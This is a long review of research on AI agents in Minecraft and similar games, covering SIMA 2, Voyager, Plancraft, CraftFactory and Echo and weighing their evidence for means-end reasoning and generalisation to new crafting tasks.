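SIMA 2 could have succeeded because Gemini knew about Minecraft or because the agent had practiced similar actions elsewhere. To test Gemini without that practice, the SIMA Team had unmodified Gemini models play the ten training environments. Flash-Lite succeeded 3.2% of the time and Pro 7.0%, despite considerable work on the prompts.

| Agent | Gemini's general knowledge | Practice with game controls | Success in training environments | Minecraft tasks completed |
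|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash-Lite | Yes | No | 3.2% | Not reported |
| Gemini Pro | Yes | No | 7.0% | Not reported |
| SIMA 1 | No | Yes | 31% | 2 of 50 |
| SIMA 2 | Yes | Yes | 65% | 26 of 50 |

The percentages may come from different mixes of tests, but the differences are too large for that to matter much. A model that can describe how to chop down a tree may still be unable to aim at one and hold the button long enough. Julian Togelius, a professor at New York University, called playing in real time from visual input alone "hard mode", as quoted in NYU's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*.

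Poor aim does not explain all of the low scores. The researchers worked on the prompts partly to get the models to write actions in a valid format, and some tasks allowed only three seconds. The results are also specific to keyboard and mouse control. Claudel (2026), in *Des agents IA de Google DeepMind ont bouclé Minecraft en 27 heures*, reports that Gemini 4 agents finished the game through programs they wrote, without seeing the screen or pressing a key.

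SIMA 1 is close to the opposite case, since it had practiced the controls but had little general knowledge. Its failure in Minecraft suggests that practice alone was not enough either. However, SIMA 2 also trained on an additional game, used a different network and could write out its reasoning, so its lead over SIMA 1 cannot all be due to knowledge. A cleaner test would train two versions of Gemini on the same play data, one of them pretrained without any Minecraft material.

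ASKA provides a rough substitute for that test. SIMA 2 beat SIMA 1 by more than 10 points there too, although Gemini probably knew little or nothing about the game. Much of the improvement in Minecraft may therefore have come from abilities that help in any game, such as recognizing objects and understanding instructions. The substitute is rough because ASKA closely resembles Valheim, which both agents had trained on, and because some of its tasks were as simple as finding a campfire.

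General knowledge probably helped most by connecting words to things on the screen. Jiang and Lu's agent did much better with unfamiliar animals when a map marked where they were on the screen. Gemini can do something similar without a separate marker because it can already recognize a zombie. Once the agent identifies the zombie, it can use fighting skills from Valheim. The *SIMA 2* announcement gives a similar example, in which the agent applies what it learned about "mining" in one game to "harvesting" in another.

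Training on gameplay also weakened some of Gemini's other abilities. Its scores fell by 8.4% on a coding test, 15.4% on a mathematics test and 19.5% on a science test, relative to the original model. The SIMA Team call this a minor regression, which understates the drop in the science score. They did not test whether the model had also forgotten facts about Minecraft, such as the recipes an agent would need to plan a crafting task.

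### Signs of means-end reasoning

SIMA 2 was not trained on Minecraft gameplay, so a routine memorized from the game cannot explain its results. It could still have carried over habits from other games, such as walking up to a tree and holding down the attack button. The six named tasks require little more than this. The results are consistent with applying single skills to new targets, and the tasks may not have required recombining skills, since a task that supplies the pickaxe has no separate skills to combine.

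SIMA 2's written reasoning may not be evidence that it plans. When the SIMA Team told it to find a campfire in ASKA, it wrote that it would start by looking around, noticed something that might be a campfire, went to check and reported that it had found one. This is sensible behavior, but Gemini Pro wrote the reasoning in the training examples after the players had already acted, so SIMA 2 learned to produce text that fits a sequence of actions. The researchers did not report how well the agent performs in Minecraft with the reasoning turned off, which would help show whether the text guides its actions or only accompanies them.

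The Gunk provides a more convincing example. SIMA 2 had to clean up patches of slime with a suction tool that none of its training games had. It read the words "ABSORB" and "HOLD" on the screen and worked out that it should hold down the left mouse button. It found a method it had not practiced, though the on-screen text was almost an instruction. People also chose the intermediate goals by giving it a series of instructions during the 15 to 20 minutes of play.

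Crafting in a new game seems to have been harder. ASKA's crafting menu differs from those in the training games, and SIMA 2 struggled with it at first. The SIMA Team then let the agent practice in ASKA on tasks that Gemini proposed, and Gemini scored its attempts. The agent learned to use the menu and built a shelter within an hour, with people again telling it which step to take next. On a separate, fixed set of ASKA tasks, it succeeded on fewer than a quarter before similar practice and on all of them afterward. Gemini supplied both the rewards and the final scores on that set, so the size of the improvement is less certain than if success had been checked against the game state.

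The practice worked without any human recordings of ASKA, but it turned ASKA into a training game, and the researchers did not report a similar experiment in Minecraft. An agent that could work out how to reach a goal through an unfamiliar menu should have needed less practice, unless its main difficulty was clicking on the right things.

The SIMA Team acknowledge that SIMA 2 has a short memory and still has trouble with long tasks that require many steps of reasoning. To get around this, they paired it with Gemini Pro, which processes recent video, keeps a written summary and gives SIMA 2 one instruction at a time. Following a diagram that provided the materials and steps, the two models gathered wood and stone, then opened the build menu and built a campfire. The researchers did not report how the pair performed on MineDojo, where Gemini, if asked for a bed, would have had to work out for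 itself that a bed requires wool.

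## Voyager: crafting items it had not made before

Voyager is a 2023 Minecraft agent that uses OpenAI's GPT-4 to choose tasks, write code to carry them out, revise code that fails and save code that works. *VOYAGER* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) tested the agent on four items that it had apparently never made, and it succeeded in all 12 trials. A version without the saved programs succeeded in 11. These results are good evidence that GPT-4 already contained the information needed to get the items and could turn it into working code with feedback from the game. But all four items are within a few steps of iron tools, which Voyager had already learned to make, so the results are weak evidence about items further from what it had made before.

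### How Voyager adds a skill

GPT-4's network stays the same throughout. Everything Voyager learns is in its library of saved programs and its record of past tasks. The agent works in a loop:

1. GPT-4 reads a text description of the agent's situation, including its inventory, nearby blocks and past tasks, and proposes a new task. Its instructions are to discover as many different things as possible without attempting anything too hard.
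2. GPT-3.5, a cheaper model, suggests how to do the task. Voyager uses the suggestion to find the five most relevant programs in its library.
3. GPT-4 writes a JavaScript program and can reuse any of those five.
4. The program runs in the game, which returns error messages and progress reports.
5. A separate call to GPT-4 judges from the agent's inventory and surroundings whether the task is complete. If it isn't, GPT-4 suggests what to change.
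6. Voyager saves a successful program with a short description. If the program failed, GPT-4 revises it, and after four failed rounds the agent moves on to another task.

In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, GPT-4 writes a program to craft a stone shovel, but the agent has too few sticks. Game messages show that the shovel needs two more sticks and that the sticks need two more planks. GPT-4 then adds code to mine a log, make planks and make sticks first. This revision works back from the shovel to the log, as means-end reasoning would. However, GPT-4 does not have to remember the recipes, because the messages list what is missing.

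Saved programs can call each other, which lets the agent recombine skills directly. For example, the program for smelting iron runs the one for crafting a furnace if the agent doesn't have a furnace. Such calls may have been rare in practice. Shi, Yuan and Liu (2026), in *Evolving Programmatic Skill Networks*, reran Voyager with an open model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, and found that hardly any saved program called another. The model could still have copied code from the programs it retrieved.

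### What API control leaves out

Voyager acts through Mineflayer commands and receives no screen images. One command mines a named block and another smelts an item. The crafting command looks up the recipe and arranges the ingredients. A program can search for ore by name within 32 blocks, even if solid rock hides it. If the agent dies, it comes back with its inventory intact.

The test therefore did not cover seeing, aiming or using menus, so Wang and colleagues left agents that play from the screen out of their comparisons.

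GPT-4 also had instructions not to propose building, placing or planting tasks, because the text description is usually not enough to confirm that they were completed. Voyager did build a house and a Nether portal, but only with human feedback.

### The four-target test

Wang and colleagues first let Voyager explore in three runs of 160 rounds. In each round, GPT-4 writes or revises a program and the game runs it. Voyager collected an average of 63 different items per run. It made iron tools in all three runs, after 21 rounds on average, and a diamond tool in one run, after 102 rounds.

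Two of the runs ended with a white bed in the list of items. The agent probably crafted the bed, since both lists also include white wool. A bed isn't needed to make a diamond pickaxe, so Voyager explored more than one branch of the tech tree. But GPT-4 chose these targets itself and was told to pick achievable ones.

Wang and colleagues tested the agent by putting it in a new world with an empty inventory and assigning it a target. GPT-4 broke the target into subgoals, and the agent had up to 50 rounds to finish. They ran the same test on AutoGPT, a general-purpose program that also uses GPT-4 to split a goal into subgoals and work through them. The table shows successes out of three trials, with the average number of rounds in successful trials in parentheses.

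| Agent | Diamond pickaxe | Golden sword | Lava bucket | Compass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | 3 (19) | 3 (18) | 3 (21) | 3 (18) | 12 of 12 |
| Voyager without its library | 2 (36) | 3 (30) | 3 (27) | 3 (26) | 11 of 12 |
| AutoGPT with Voyager's library | 1 (39) | 1 (30) | 0 | 2 (30) | 4 of 12 |
| AutoGPT | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 12 |

Twelve trials are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. If the trials were independent, a 95% confidence interval for 12 successes would run from about 74% to 100%. The difference between 12 and 11 successes could easily be due to chance.

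### How far the targets are from iron tools

An iron pickaxe takes three iron ingots and two sticks, according to Anthropic's *mining* (2026), a set of instructions for Minecraft agents. An agent starting with nothing must first make a stone pickaxe, then mine and smelt iron ore. The table shows what each target requires after that.

| Target | Made from | Steps left once the agent has an iron pickaxe |
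|---|---|---|
| Diamond pickaxe | 3 diamonds, 2 sticks | Mine diamonds, craft the pickaxe |
| Golden sword | 2 gold ingots, 1 stick | Mine gold ore, smelt it, craft the sword |
| Compass | 4 iron ingots, 1 redstone dust | Mine redstone, get more iron, craft the compass |
| Lava bucket | 3 iron ingots, lava | Get more iron, craft a bucket, fill it with lava |

Three of the targets depend on an iron pickaxe, which is needed to mine diamond, gold and redstone ore. The lava bucket can be made slightly earlier, because it needs iron ingots but not the pickaxe.

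Each target therefore adds only two or three steps to a sequence that Voyager had completed in every exploration run. Most of these steps also resemble ones it had already done. Mining gold, for example, takes the same command as mining iron, with a different name. Success shows that Voyager could extend a known sequence by a few steps. A cake would have been a better test of longer extensions, because it requires wheat, sugar, an egg and milk. Voyager had collected none of these, though it may have collected a chicken, the source of eggs.

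### Whether the library already contained the answers

None of the four targets appears in the published lists of items from the exploration runs. But the icon key for the paper's chart of discovered items includes a compass, a golden sword and a lava bucket, so the targets may not all have been new.

Even if they were, the library may have held programs for very similar items. The three runs differed a great deal in this respect.

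| Target | Closest items in runs 1 and 2 | Closest items in run 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond, diamond sword |
| Golden sword | Iron sword | Gold ingot, diamond sword |
| Compass | Iron ingot | Redstone, clock |
| Lava bucket | Water bucket | Iron ingot |

Voyager made a diamond sword in run 3, so the library from that run probably included programs for finding diamonds and crafting with them. With that library, the diamond pickaxe would hardly have been a new problem. A compass would also have been easy, since its recipe is a clock's with iron in place of gold. With a library from either of the other runs, GPT-4 would have had to write new code to find diamonds, gold and redstone, but it could have adapted a program for filling a bucket with water.

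Wang and colleagues do not say which library they used for the test. The example in the documentation for the released code, MineDojo's *Voyager*, loads a library called "trial1" and gives a diamond pickaxe as a possible task. If "trial1" comes from the first exploration run and the researchers used it for the test, there was no diamond program to reuse. This is only a hint, because the example may not match the experiment.

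### What the library contributed

Voyager's 11 successes without a library are more informative than its 12 with one, because without the library it had no programs saved from exploration, for diamonds or anything else, to use. It still obtained every target at least twice with only GPT-4, the supplied commands and feedback from the game.

The library's clearest benefit was speed. Successful trials took about 19 rounds with it and 29 without. Much of the saving probably came from the early steps that all the targets share. Voyager had needed 21 rounds to first reach iron tools during exploration, but in the test it made a diamond pickaxe from nothing in 19. A control with a library from unrelated tasks would have helped show whether the saved programs made the new steps easier.

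Having a definite target also seems to have helped. Without a library, Voyager never made a diamond tool in three exploration runs of 160 rounds each. When the test gave it a diamond pickaxe as the target, still without a library, it made one in two of three trials, after an average of 36 rounds.

GPT-4's knowledge was necessary but not sufficient, because AutoGPT also used GPT-4 and failed every time without the library. One likely reason is that AutoGPT treats a subgoal as complete if the code runs without an error, even when the code achieved nothing. Voyager checks the result, and when Wang and colleagues removed this check during exploration, the number of items it discovered fell by 73%. With the library, AutoGPT's successes rose from 0 to 4, so the saved programs could help a different agent, though not enough to make up for its other weaknesses.

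It is unclear from the results how much Voyager relied on GPT-4's knowledge of recipes and how much on its programming skill. Voyager discovered 5.7 times as many items when GPT-4 wrote the code as when GPT-3.5 did, but GPT-3.5 is weaker at both recipes and programming. Error messages also made up for some gaps in recipe knowledge by listing missing ingredients. Later tests measure recipe knowledge and planning separately.

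Another experiment suggests that Voyager depended on receiving tasks in a sensible order. Wang and colleagues replaced GPT-4's choice of task with items picked at random from 101 that Voyager had obtained before, and the number of items it discovered fell by 93%. An agent that could reliably work out the steps to any target would have done better, although four rounds per task left little time to gather everything from scratch.

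In the four-target test, GPT-4 broke each target into ordered subgoals. This is closer to means-end reasoning than anything STEVE-1 or GROOT did, since no person chose the steps. GPT-4 may also have been recalling the steps, because it had probably learned from many online guides to making a diamond pickaxe. Voyager's documentation warns that the subgoals are occasionally illogical and tells users to rerun the decomposition if they notice a problem.

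### Copper swords and cobblestone fuel

GPT-4 sometimes proposed crafting a "copper sword" or a "copper chestplate", neither of which existed in Minecraft 1.19, the version Voyager used. The guess was reasonable, because the game had copper ingots and let players make swords and chestplates from iron, gold and diamond. GPT-4 seems to have extended this pattern to copper without knowing whether the items existed.

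GPT-4 also tended to use cobblestone as furnace fuel, even though cobblestone does not burn and its instructions included an example that used planks as fuel.

Feedback could correct some errors of this kind. When GPT-4 tried to craft an "acacia axe", the game reported that no such item existed, and GPT-4 switched to a wooden axe made from acacia planks. No revision could have produced a copper sword, though, so the best Voyager could do was give up and try another task.

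GPT-4 also sometimes misjudged whether a program had worked. For example, it did not always recognize that string in the inventory meant the agent had killed a spider. Since Voyager saves a program only when GPT-4 judges that it worked, such mistakes could keep a useful skill out of the library.

*Lomekwi* (2026), a study of how language-model agents discover tools, uses Voyager to distinguish discovery from recall. To obtain rotten flesh, an agent has to come across a zombie and realize that zombies drop it. GPT-4 already knew this, but a person new to the game would have to discover it. GPT-4, which wrote Voyager's programs, also already knew about the four targets, even though they were new to Voyager's library.

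### How researchers have tested later agents

Voyager's results are now mainly of historical interest. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (October 2026) reported agents completing a far longer task than making a compass. Between the two papers, researchers tested several agents that save skills as Voyager does, but few of the tests used clearly new targets.

In *GATE*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025) repeated the four-target test with GPT-4o. Their agent, also called GATE, records which of its saved programs call each other and uses those links to find relevant ones. It succeeded in all 12 trials, compared with 10 for Voyager and 9 for GATE without the links. All five failures were on the lava bucket, perhaps because the last step is to find lava and scoop it up, so a list of missing ingredients would not help. Here, how the agent organized its programs appears to have affected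 success as well as speed, though three trials per target are again very few.

Luo and colleagues call the targets unseen, but their item lists show that GATE had already made one of them, a diamond pickaxe, in all three exploration runs, and Voyager had made it in two runs. Parts of their appendix call this target a diamond hoe, which would have been new.

Shi and colleagues tested how far agents could get up the tech tree. Voyager made diamond tools in only 2 of 6 runs, even with GPT-5-mini, a much newer model than the original GPT-4. Their own agent, PSN, made them in all 6 runs, after an average of 35 rounds, and obtained obsidian in one run. PSN records what each saved program requires and produces. Like XENON, it works back from the goal using a hand-written search, but it searches through programs instead of items. It asks the language model for a plan only when this search fails.

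PSN also succeeded more often on a fixed series of tasks that required combining skills, at 84.6% compared with 68.8% for Voyager's library after Claude Opus 4.5 had tidied it up. These rates match 11 out of 13 and 11 out of 16, so there may have been few attempts. Shi and colleagues also found that Voyager got worse at tasks it had already mastered as it learned new ones, even though its library was supposed to prevent forgetting.

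Newer models make fewer factual mistakes. Shi and colleagues expanded the instructions for diagnosing failures to include rules about which tools can mine which materials. This raised the share of correct diagnoses by 33 percentage points with Qwen3-Coder-Next, which had claimed that raw iron does not exist in the game, but by only 2 points with GPT-5-mini.

Other tests don't primarily measure whether an agent can craft new items. *Odyssey* (2024) gives its agent a ready-made skill library and reports that the agent obtains a diamond within ten minutes 92.5% of the time. According to a survey, *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), people wrote the library's 223 skills, adapting some from Voyager. Asking for a new item then mostly tests whether those skills already cover it. The "held-out" tasks in *PEAM* come largely from Voyager's route through the tech tree. *MineEvolve* (2026) saves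 remedies for failures as well as successful skills, and its gains were largest on tasks involving iron, redstone, diamonds and armor. This suggests that saved experience helps with long chains of steps, but these tasks are well-known parts of the game.

*MC-EvoBench* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) added the controls that the four-target test lacked. An agent first practices some tasks, then starts a related one in a reset world with an empty inventory, keeping only what it has stored. Song and colleagues compared this with having no stored experience, experience from unrelated tasks, and related experience in a shuffled order. They found no reliable benefit from related experience. It did not help with new wooden or stone tools, and a small gain in crafting with a different type of wood depended on one of the five seeds.

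Song and colleagues did not test Voyager, so this does not contradict Voyager's results. They separately tested basic ability, mostly in agents under low-level control, and the best agent completed only 8.4% of the planned steps. Many attempts ended while the agent was still trying to collect wood or craft its first items, before stored knowledge about later steps could matter.

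## Plancraft, CraftFactory and Echo: tests of recipe planning

Plancraft (2024) and CraftFactory (2025) are benchmarks for crafting in Minecraft, and Echo (2026) is an agent that uses its past successes to attempt new tasks. Experiments with all three offer evidence on whether agents can make a new item when remembering its recipe is not enough. In Plancraft, the language models' biggest obstacle was not knowing the recipes, but even with perfect recipes they failed most of the longest tasks. The agents tested in CraftFactory struggled with new combinations of items and squares, and often with familiar ones. When the normal item for a task was missing, Echo and two rival agents usually managed the task without it within 30 episodes. This result is the most direct sign of means-end reasoning among the cases so far, but the agents may have remembered the substitutes rather than worked them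 out.

### Crafting without the rest of the game

Full-game tests measure execution as well as planning. When Lee and colleagues gave XENON a perfect graph of which items require which others, the agent made a diamond pickaxe in 72% of attempts but a diamond chestplate in only 20%, probably because a chestplate needs eight diamonds and a pickaxe needs three. Both items took 13 subgoals.

*Plancraft* (Dagan, Keller and Lascarides, 2024) studies planning more directly by keeping only Minecraft's crafting screen. The screen has nine grid squares, 36 storage slots and one slot where the finished item appears. The agent reads a list of what each slot contains and can either move items between slots or smelt them. It never has to find a tree or aim a mouse. However, it has to put each ingredient in a suitable square, whereas agents in MineDojo can craft an item just by naming it.

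In one task, the agent must make a green bed from an inventory that includes a white bed and a cactus. It has to smelt the cactus into green dye, move the dye and the white bed onto the grid, and then move the green bed into storage. The recipe for a green bed uses dye, not cactus, so the agent has to work back one more step from the dye to the cactus.

Dagan and colleagues generated tasks by picking a target, then a recipe for it, then recipes for its ingredients, until they reached the materials to put in the inventory. They added 4, 8 or 16 irrelevant items as distractors. Tasks that involve more items and recipes count as harder. The agent has at most 30 steps.

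They also wrote a reference planner, a conventional program with access to every recipe. It identifies the recipes that could contribute to the target and tries them in different orders, storing intermediate results to avoid repeating work. It then turns the shortest sequence of recipes it finds into individual moves and smelts. Its plans can be longer than necessary because it does not combine actions across recipes or smelt several items at once. The researchers kept only solvable tasks that the planner could finish within 30 steps, so a perfect score was possible.

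### The effect of supplying the recipes

Dagan and colleagues tested several language models on 97 solvable tasks, running each task five times. The models could write out their reasoning before acting, and in some runs they could also search for recipes. The search tool returned exact recipes from the game's files, including where to place each ingredient. The paper describes this as access to the Minecraft wiki, but the experiments did not use the wiki pages the researchers had collected. The results therefore show the effect of a perfect recipe lookup, which is more help than a wiki page would give.

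The table shows success rates in percent without and with the lookup.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | All solvable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14 → 44 | 0 → 14 | 0 → 2 | 6 → 22 |
| GPT-4o mini | 21 → 46 | 5 → 13 | 1 → 2 | 10 → 23 |
| Qwen3 30B | 34 → 48 | 23 → 38 | 3 → 7 | 20 → 30 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 38 → 83 | 20 → 69 | 0 → 8 | 20 → 52 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45 → 91 | 30 → 83 | 2 → 31 | 26 → 67 |
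| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 61 → 62 | 48 → 54 | 10 → 10 | 39 → 41 |

These models are small or old by current standards, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. But the scores show that missing recipe knowledge caused many of the failures. With the lookup, Llama 70B's success rate rose from 25% to 80% on recipes that require a particular arrangement, and from 12% to 42% on tasks that mix recipe types.

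Even with perfect recipes, Llama 70B failed 69% of the hard tasks. Some of these failures probably came from planning. The lookup covers one item at a time, so the agent has to decide which ingredients to look up next. It also returns every recipe for the item, even those the agent lacks the materials for. A search for an iron ingot, for example, returns recipes for taking apart an iron block, smelting ore, and combining nine nuggets, and the agent has to choose the one that suits its inventory.

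Long tasks also give an agent more chances to make mistakes. An agent that got each action right 95% of the time and never recovered from a mistake would complete a 23-action plan only 31% of the time, even if the plan was perfect. When Llama 70B succeeded, it used about four more actions than the planner, which could exceed the limit on the longest tasks. The 31% is therefore a poor estimate of how often the model could plan a hard task.

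A model can succeed at an easy task without a sound plan. Llama 8B once had to make light gray glazed terracotta, which only requires smelting the light gray terracotta already in its inventory. Its plan called for getting dye from a black bed, and it moved an irrelevant item onto the grid before smelting the terracotta and succeeding.

Dagan and colleagues also improved the small model, Llama 8B, by fine-tuning it on about 1,000 of the planner's solutions. Its success rate with only the two basic actions rose from 4% to 40%. The fine-tuned model almost never used the recipe lookup, so access to it made little difference. The full test set includes 128 target items that are absent from the training tasks, but the researchers do not report separate scores for them. It is therefore unclear whether the model learned to plan or just learned the recipes and arrangements in its training examples.

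### Tasks with no solution

The evaluation also included 20 tasks that the researchers had made impossible by removing a key material. In some runs, the agent could end an attempt by declaring the task impossible. In principle, recognizing an impossible task is a demanding test of means-end reasoning, because the agent has to rule out every route to the target.

Most of the models labeled tasks impossible too readily. With the recipe lookup, Llama 8B labeled about 85% of tasks impossible, and its success rate on solvable tasks fell from 22% to 12%. Its F1 score for identifying impossible tasks was 32 out of 100, barely above the 29 that an agent would get by labeling every task impossible. Llama 70B did much better, scoring 71 with the lookup and 45 without it. The lookup also helped it complete solvable tasks.

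Llama 8B sometimes made very basic mistakes. In another attempt at the terracotta task, it looked up the correct recipe, wrote that it had one piece of light gray terracotta, and called the task impossible because the piece was not in the output slot.

An agent could also reach a correct answer through an incomplete check. When asked for a diorite wall, Llama 8B found that the recipe takes six blocks of diorite, saw that it had none and gave up. The task was impossible, and Dagan and colleagues present this as successful planning, but the agent never looked up whether it could make diorite from other items in its inventory. An agent that checks only the immediate ingredients would also give up on the green bed, because the inventory contains cactus rather than dye.

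### Newer models on Plancraft

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini and Claude families on 100 Plancraft tasks. Working alone, the models succeeded 56.8% of the time on average, and the three Claude models averaged 68%. These results don't show whether models have improved since Llama 70B scored 67%, because the setups differ too much. Kim and colleagues included small models such as GPT-5 nano, limited how much reasoning each system could do, and did not tune the prompts for each model. They do not break the scores down by difficulty, so there is no updated figure for the hard tasks.

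Teams of agents did worse, averaging between 17.0% and 34.6% depending on how they communicated. This was because the extra messages used up computation that the agents needed for the task. To make a diorite wall, for example, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the diorite onto the grid and took the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check an inventory that all of them could see, and a third to do the crafting.

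*Agents that Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of five agents running on GPT-5.4, a much newer model. The teams scored 44.2% with improved prompts for three agents and 41.5% with improved prompts for all five. Each agent had its own role and tools, so these scores don't show what GPT-5.4 could do alone. They are also a poor guide to current planning ability, since agents using newer models have finished the full game.

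### CraftFactory and new combinations

*CraftFactory* (Hou, Zhao and Zhao, 2025) tests whether agents can recombine skills, a more basic ability than recipe planning. The agents see the crafting screen as an image and drag items with a mouse. The instruction lists each item and the square it belongs in, so the agent has no steps to work out. Only the combination of items and squares may be new. Hou and colleagues also describe a harder kind of generalization, in which the agent must first craft some of the ingredients, but they do not focus on it.

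In the main example, the agent learns from demonstrations of dragging single items to single squares and of crafting a torch, which is made by placing coal above a stick. It then has to craft a lever, which is made by placing a stick above a cobblestone. The agent has practiced the individual drags and learned from the torch demonstrations how to join two of them, but it has never practiced this pair.

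Hou and colleagues propose a formula for how well a set of training and test tasks measures this ability:

CG = *D*<sub>instr</sub> + *αF*<sub>comp</sub> + *βF*<sub>state</sub>

*D*<sub>instr</sub> is larger when the training and test instructions combine their parts in more different ways. *F*<sub>comp</sub> is larger when the individual items and squares appear about equally often in both sets, and *F*<sub>state</sub> is larger when the screens look alike. *α* and *β* are the weights on these two similarities. A good test therefore combines familiar parts in new ways.

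The researchers built all their agents on VPT's network design and trained them by imitation on roughly 100 recordings per task. The agents differed in how they processed the instruction:

- The meta-learning agent reads it as a sequence, using a method developed for language tasks.
- The self-attention agent lets each part of the instruction affect how the network represents the others.
- The equivariant-map agent aims to make rearranging the instruction cause a matching change in its internal representation.
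- The baseline, also called CraftFactory, uses a simpler network.

The table shows success rates in percent, from 120 attempts per score.

| Agent | One drag, seen | One drag, unseen | Several drags, seen | Two drags, unseen | Three or more drags, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-learning | 28.2 | 25.5 | 7.2 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| Self-attention | 4.6 | 6.1 | 11.5 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| Equivariant map | 31.3 | 19.3 | 7.5 | 5.2 | 0.0 |
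| Baseline | 35.7 | 4.5 | 7.4 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| Average | 25.0 | 13.9 | 8.4 | 3.3 | 0.5 |

For a single drag, the average fell by almost half on unseen combinations, but the drop varied widely by method. The baseline went from best to worst, mostly because it picked up the wrong item. The meta-learning agent lost less than three points, so its difficulty was with dragging in general, not new combinations.

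The scores for several drags are much weaker evidence about generalization, because the agents failed about nine times out of ten even on seen combinations. A score of 0.9% is about one success in 120 attempts. Hou and colleagues attribute these failures to a kind of amnesia, in which the agent loses track of earlier steps. They expected that an agent with the basic dragging skills could craft any new item, but none of their agents had learned to chain those skills reliably.

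GROW's agent did far better on crafting tasks left out of its reinforcement learning, but it had much more training and could use the recipe book. CraftFactory's agents had to place each ingredient themselves, and their results suggest how much easier the recipe book makes crafting.

### How Echo reuses experience

Echo uses each success to look for related tasks that it could do in a similar way. In *Experience Transfer for Multimodal LLM Agents in Minecraft Game* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), it records each success under five headings: how things are arranged, what properties they have, which steps change them, what they are for, and how the agent interacts with them.

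Echo then chooses one of its successes and retrieves the most similar records, up to eight in the tests. A language model reads these examples and proposes a new task as a sequence of actions. Echo tries the sequence and adds it to its memory if it works. Earlier agents mostly searched their memories for help with a goal they already had, whereas Echo also uses its memory to find new goals.

In one example, Echo adapts the procedure for a wooden pickaxe to make a stone one. Its records describe both planks and stone as materials for tools and buildings, so it proposes the same procedure with stone in place of planks. However, the new plan starts by mining stone with the wooden pickaxe. That step isn't in the record for the wooden pickaxe, so it must have come from another record or from the language model's own knowledge. Many guides explain how to make a stone pickaxe, so the example does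 not show that Echo needed the analogy with the wooden one.

Li and colleagues report that Echo obtained new items 1.3 to 1.7 times as fast as the other agents, often getting several similar ones in quick succession. This pattern is what one would expect if a success with one item helped with its relatives. They also compared the agents on four families of tasks, starting without any experience of the tasks:

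- recipes, consisting of a bed, an iron pickaxe and a shield
- functional equivalence, in which the usual item is missing and another has to serve
- crafting chains, such as a set of stone tools or a full set of iron armor
- utility blocks, meaning the crafting grid, crafting table and furnace

With eight examples, Echo's success rate within 30 episodes was 92.5% for the bed and 87.5% for the iron pickaxe. The other agents also did at least as well on the bed as on the pickaxe. This is not surprising, since a bed needs no metal, but it is consistent with agents planning from the target instead of following one sequence toward iron tools.

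### When the usual item is missing

The functional-equivalence tasks (BridgeEq, SmeltEq and WeaponEq) remove the usual item. This should stall an agent that follows a memorized routine, but not one that reasons from means to ends.

JARVIS-1 and MrSteve came closest to Echo on these tasks. JARVIS-1 stores plans that worked and checks new ones, while MrSteve records what happened, where and when. The table gives success rates in percent within 10 and 30 episodes.

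| Agent | BridgeEq | SmeltEq | WeaponEq | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Echo, eight examples | 50.0 / 80.0 | 47.5 / 80.0 | 45.0 / 75.0 | 47.5 / 78.3 |
| MrSteve | 47.5 / 77.5 | 45.0 / 77.5 | 42.5 / 72.5 | 45.0 / 75.8 |
| JARVIS-1 | 47.5 / 77.5 | 45.0 / 75.0 | 40.0 / 70.0 | 44.2 / 74.2 |
| Echo, four examples | 40.0 / 72.5 | 35.0 / 62.5 | 40.0 / 65.0 | 38.3 / 66.7 |
| Echo, one example | 37.5 / 60.0 | 32.5 / 65.0 | 27.5 / 50.0 | 32.5 / 58.3 |
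| Voyager | 17.5 / 40.0 | 15.0 / 35.0 | 15.0 / 32.5 | 15.8 / 35.8 |

Echo's lead is too small to be reliable. With eight examples, it beat MrSteve by 2.5 points on every task and JARVIS-1 by 2.5 to 5 points, but with four or fewer, its averages were lower than theirs. Li and colleagues do not give error bars. Every individual score is a multiple of 2.5, which would fit 40 attempts per task. If so, Echo's lead over MrSteve was one extra success per task, and a 95% confidence interval for the average difference after 30 episodes would run from about −8 to +13 points. The paper's text also contradicts the scores by describing MrSteve as the best at these tasks and Echo as falling short of JARVIS-1's peak.

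The success rates are more impressive than the differences between them. All three agents succeeded at least 70% of the time within 30 episodes, which would be hard to explain if they could only repeat fixed routines. But the experiment has no matching tasks in which the usual item is available, so it does not show how much the item's absence lowered their success rates.

It is also unclear how much reasoning the substitutions required, because Li and colleagues do not specify which items were missing or what could replace them. Some substitutions are common knowledge among players. A language model could have learned from a guide, for example, that charcoal works as furnace fuel in place of coal, and would then only need to recall it. The agents also had up to 30 episodes, so they could have found substitutes by trial and error. Scores for first attempts would be better evidence that they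 had worked out a substitute in advance.

MrSteve's results are another reason for caution. It averaged 75.8% on these tasks within 30 episodes, but only 40.0% on the bed and 37.5% on the iron pickaxe. An agent good at finding other ways to reach a goal should have done better on ordinary recipes. Since MrSteve specializes in remembering where it has seen things, success on these tasks may have depended as much on locating a substitute as on thinking of one.

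Li and colleagues also tested the agents with parts removed. Without the descriptions of what items are for, Echo's success on functional equivalence fell by 9%. A drop of that size leaves most of the successes intact, although Li and colleagues write that it "almost disables the tasks". Removing JARVIS-1's self-check cut its average within 30 episodes from 74.2% to 55.8%, so checking a plan seems to have helped JARVIS-1 more than explicit knowledge of each item's function helped Echo.

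A more convincing test would remove the usual item and leave only a substitute that no guide mentions. Changing the game's rules, as *Mars* does, would also work.

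## Building structures from a description

In a building task, the agent receives a description, such as a huge volcano made of ice, and has to decide what the structure will look like. In ordinary survival play, the agent must invent a design, place the blocks accurately and obtain the materials. Researchers often call the combination of these three abilities creativity, but most tests cover only one or two of them. By 2023, agents could put up simple buildings. Models tested in 2025 and 2026 were still poor at specifying exactly which block goes where, and they usually failed when the structure had to work as a machine. None of the tests measured whether a design was unlike those the agent or model had learned from, so there is little evidence on whether any of them produced one.

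### Human judges and human help

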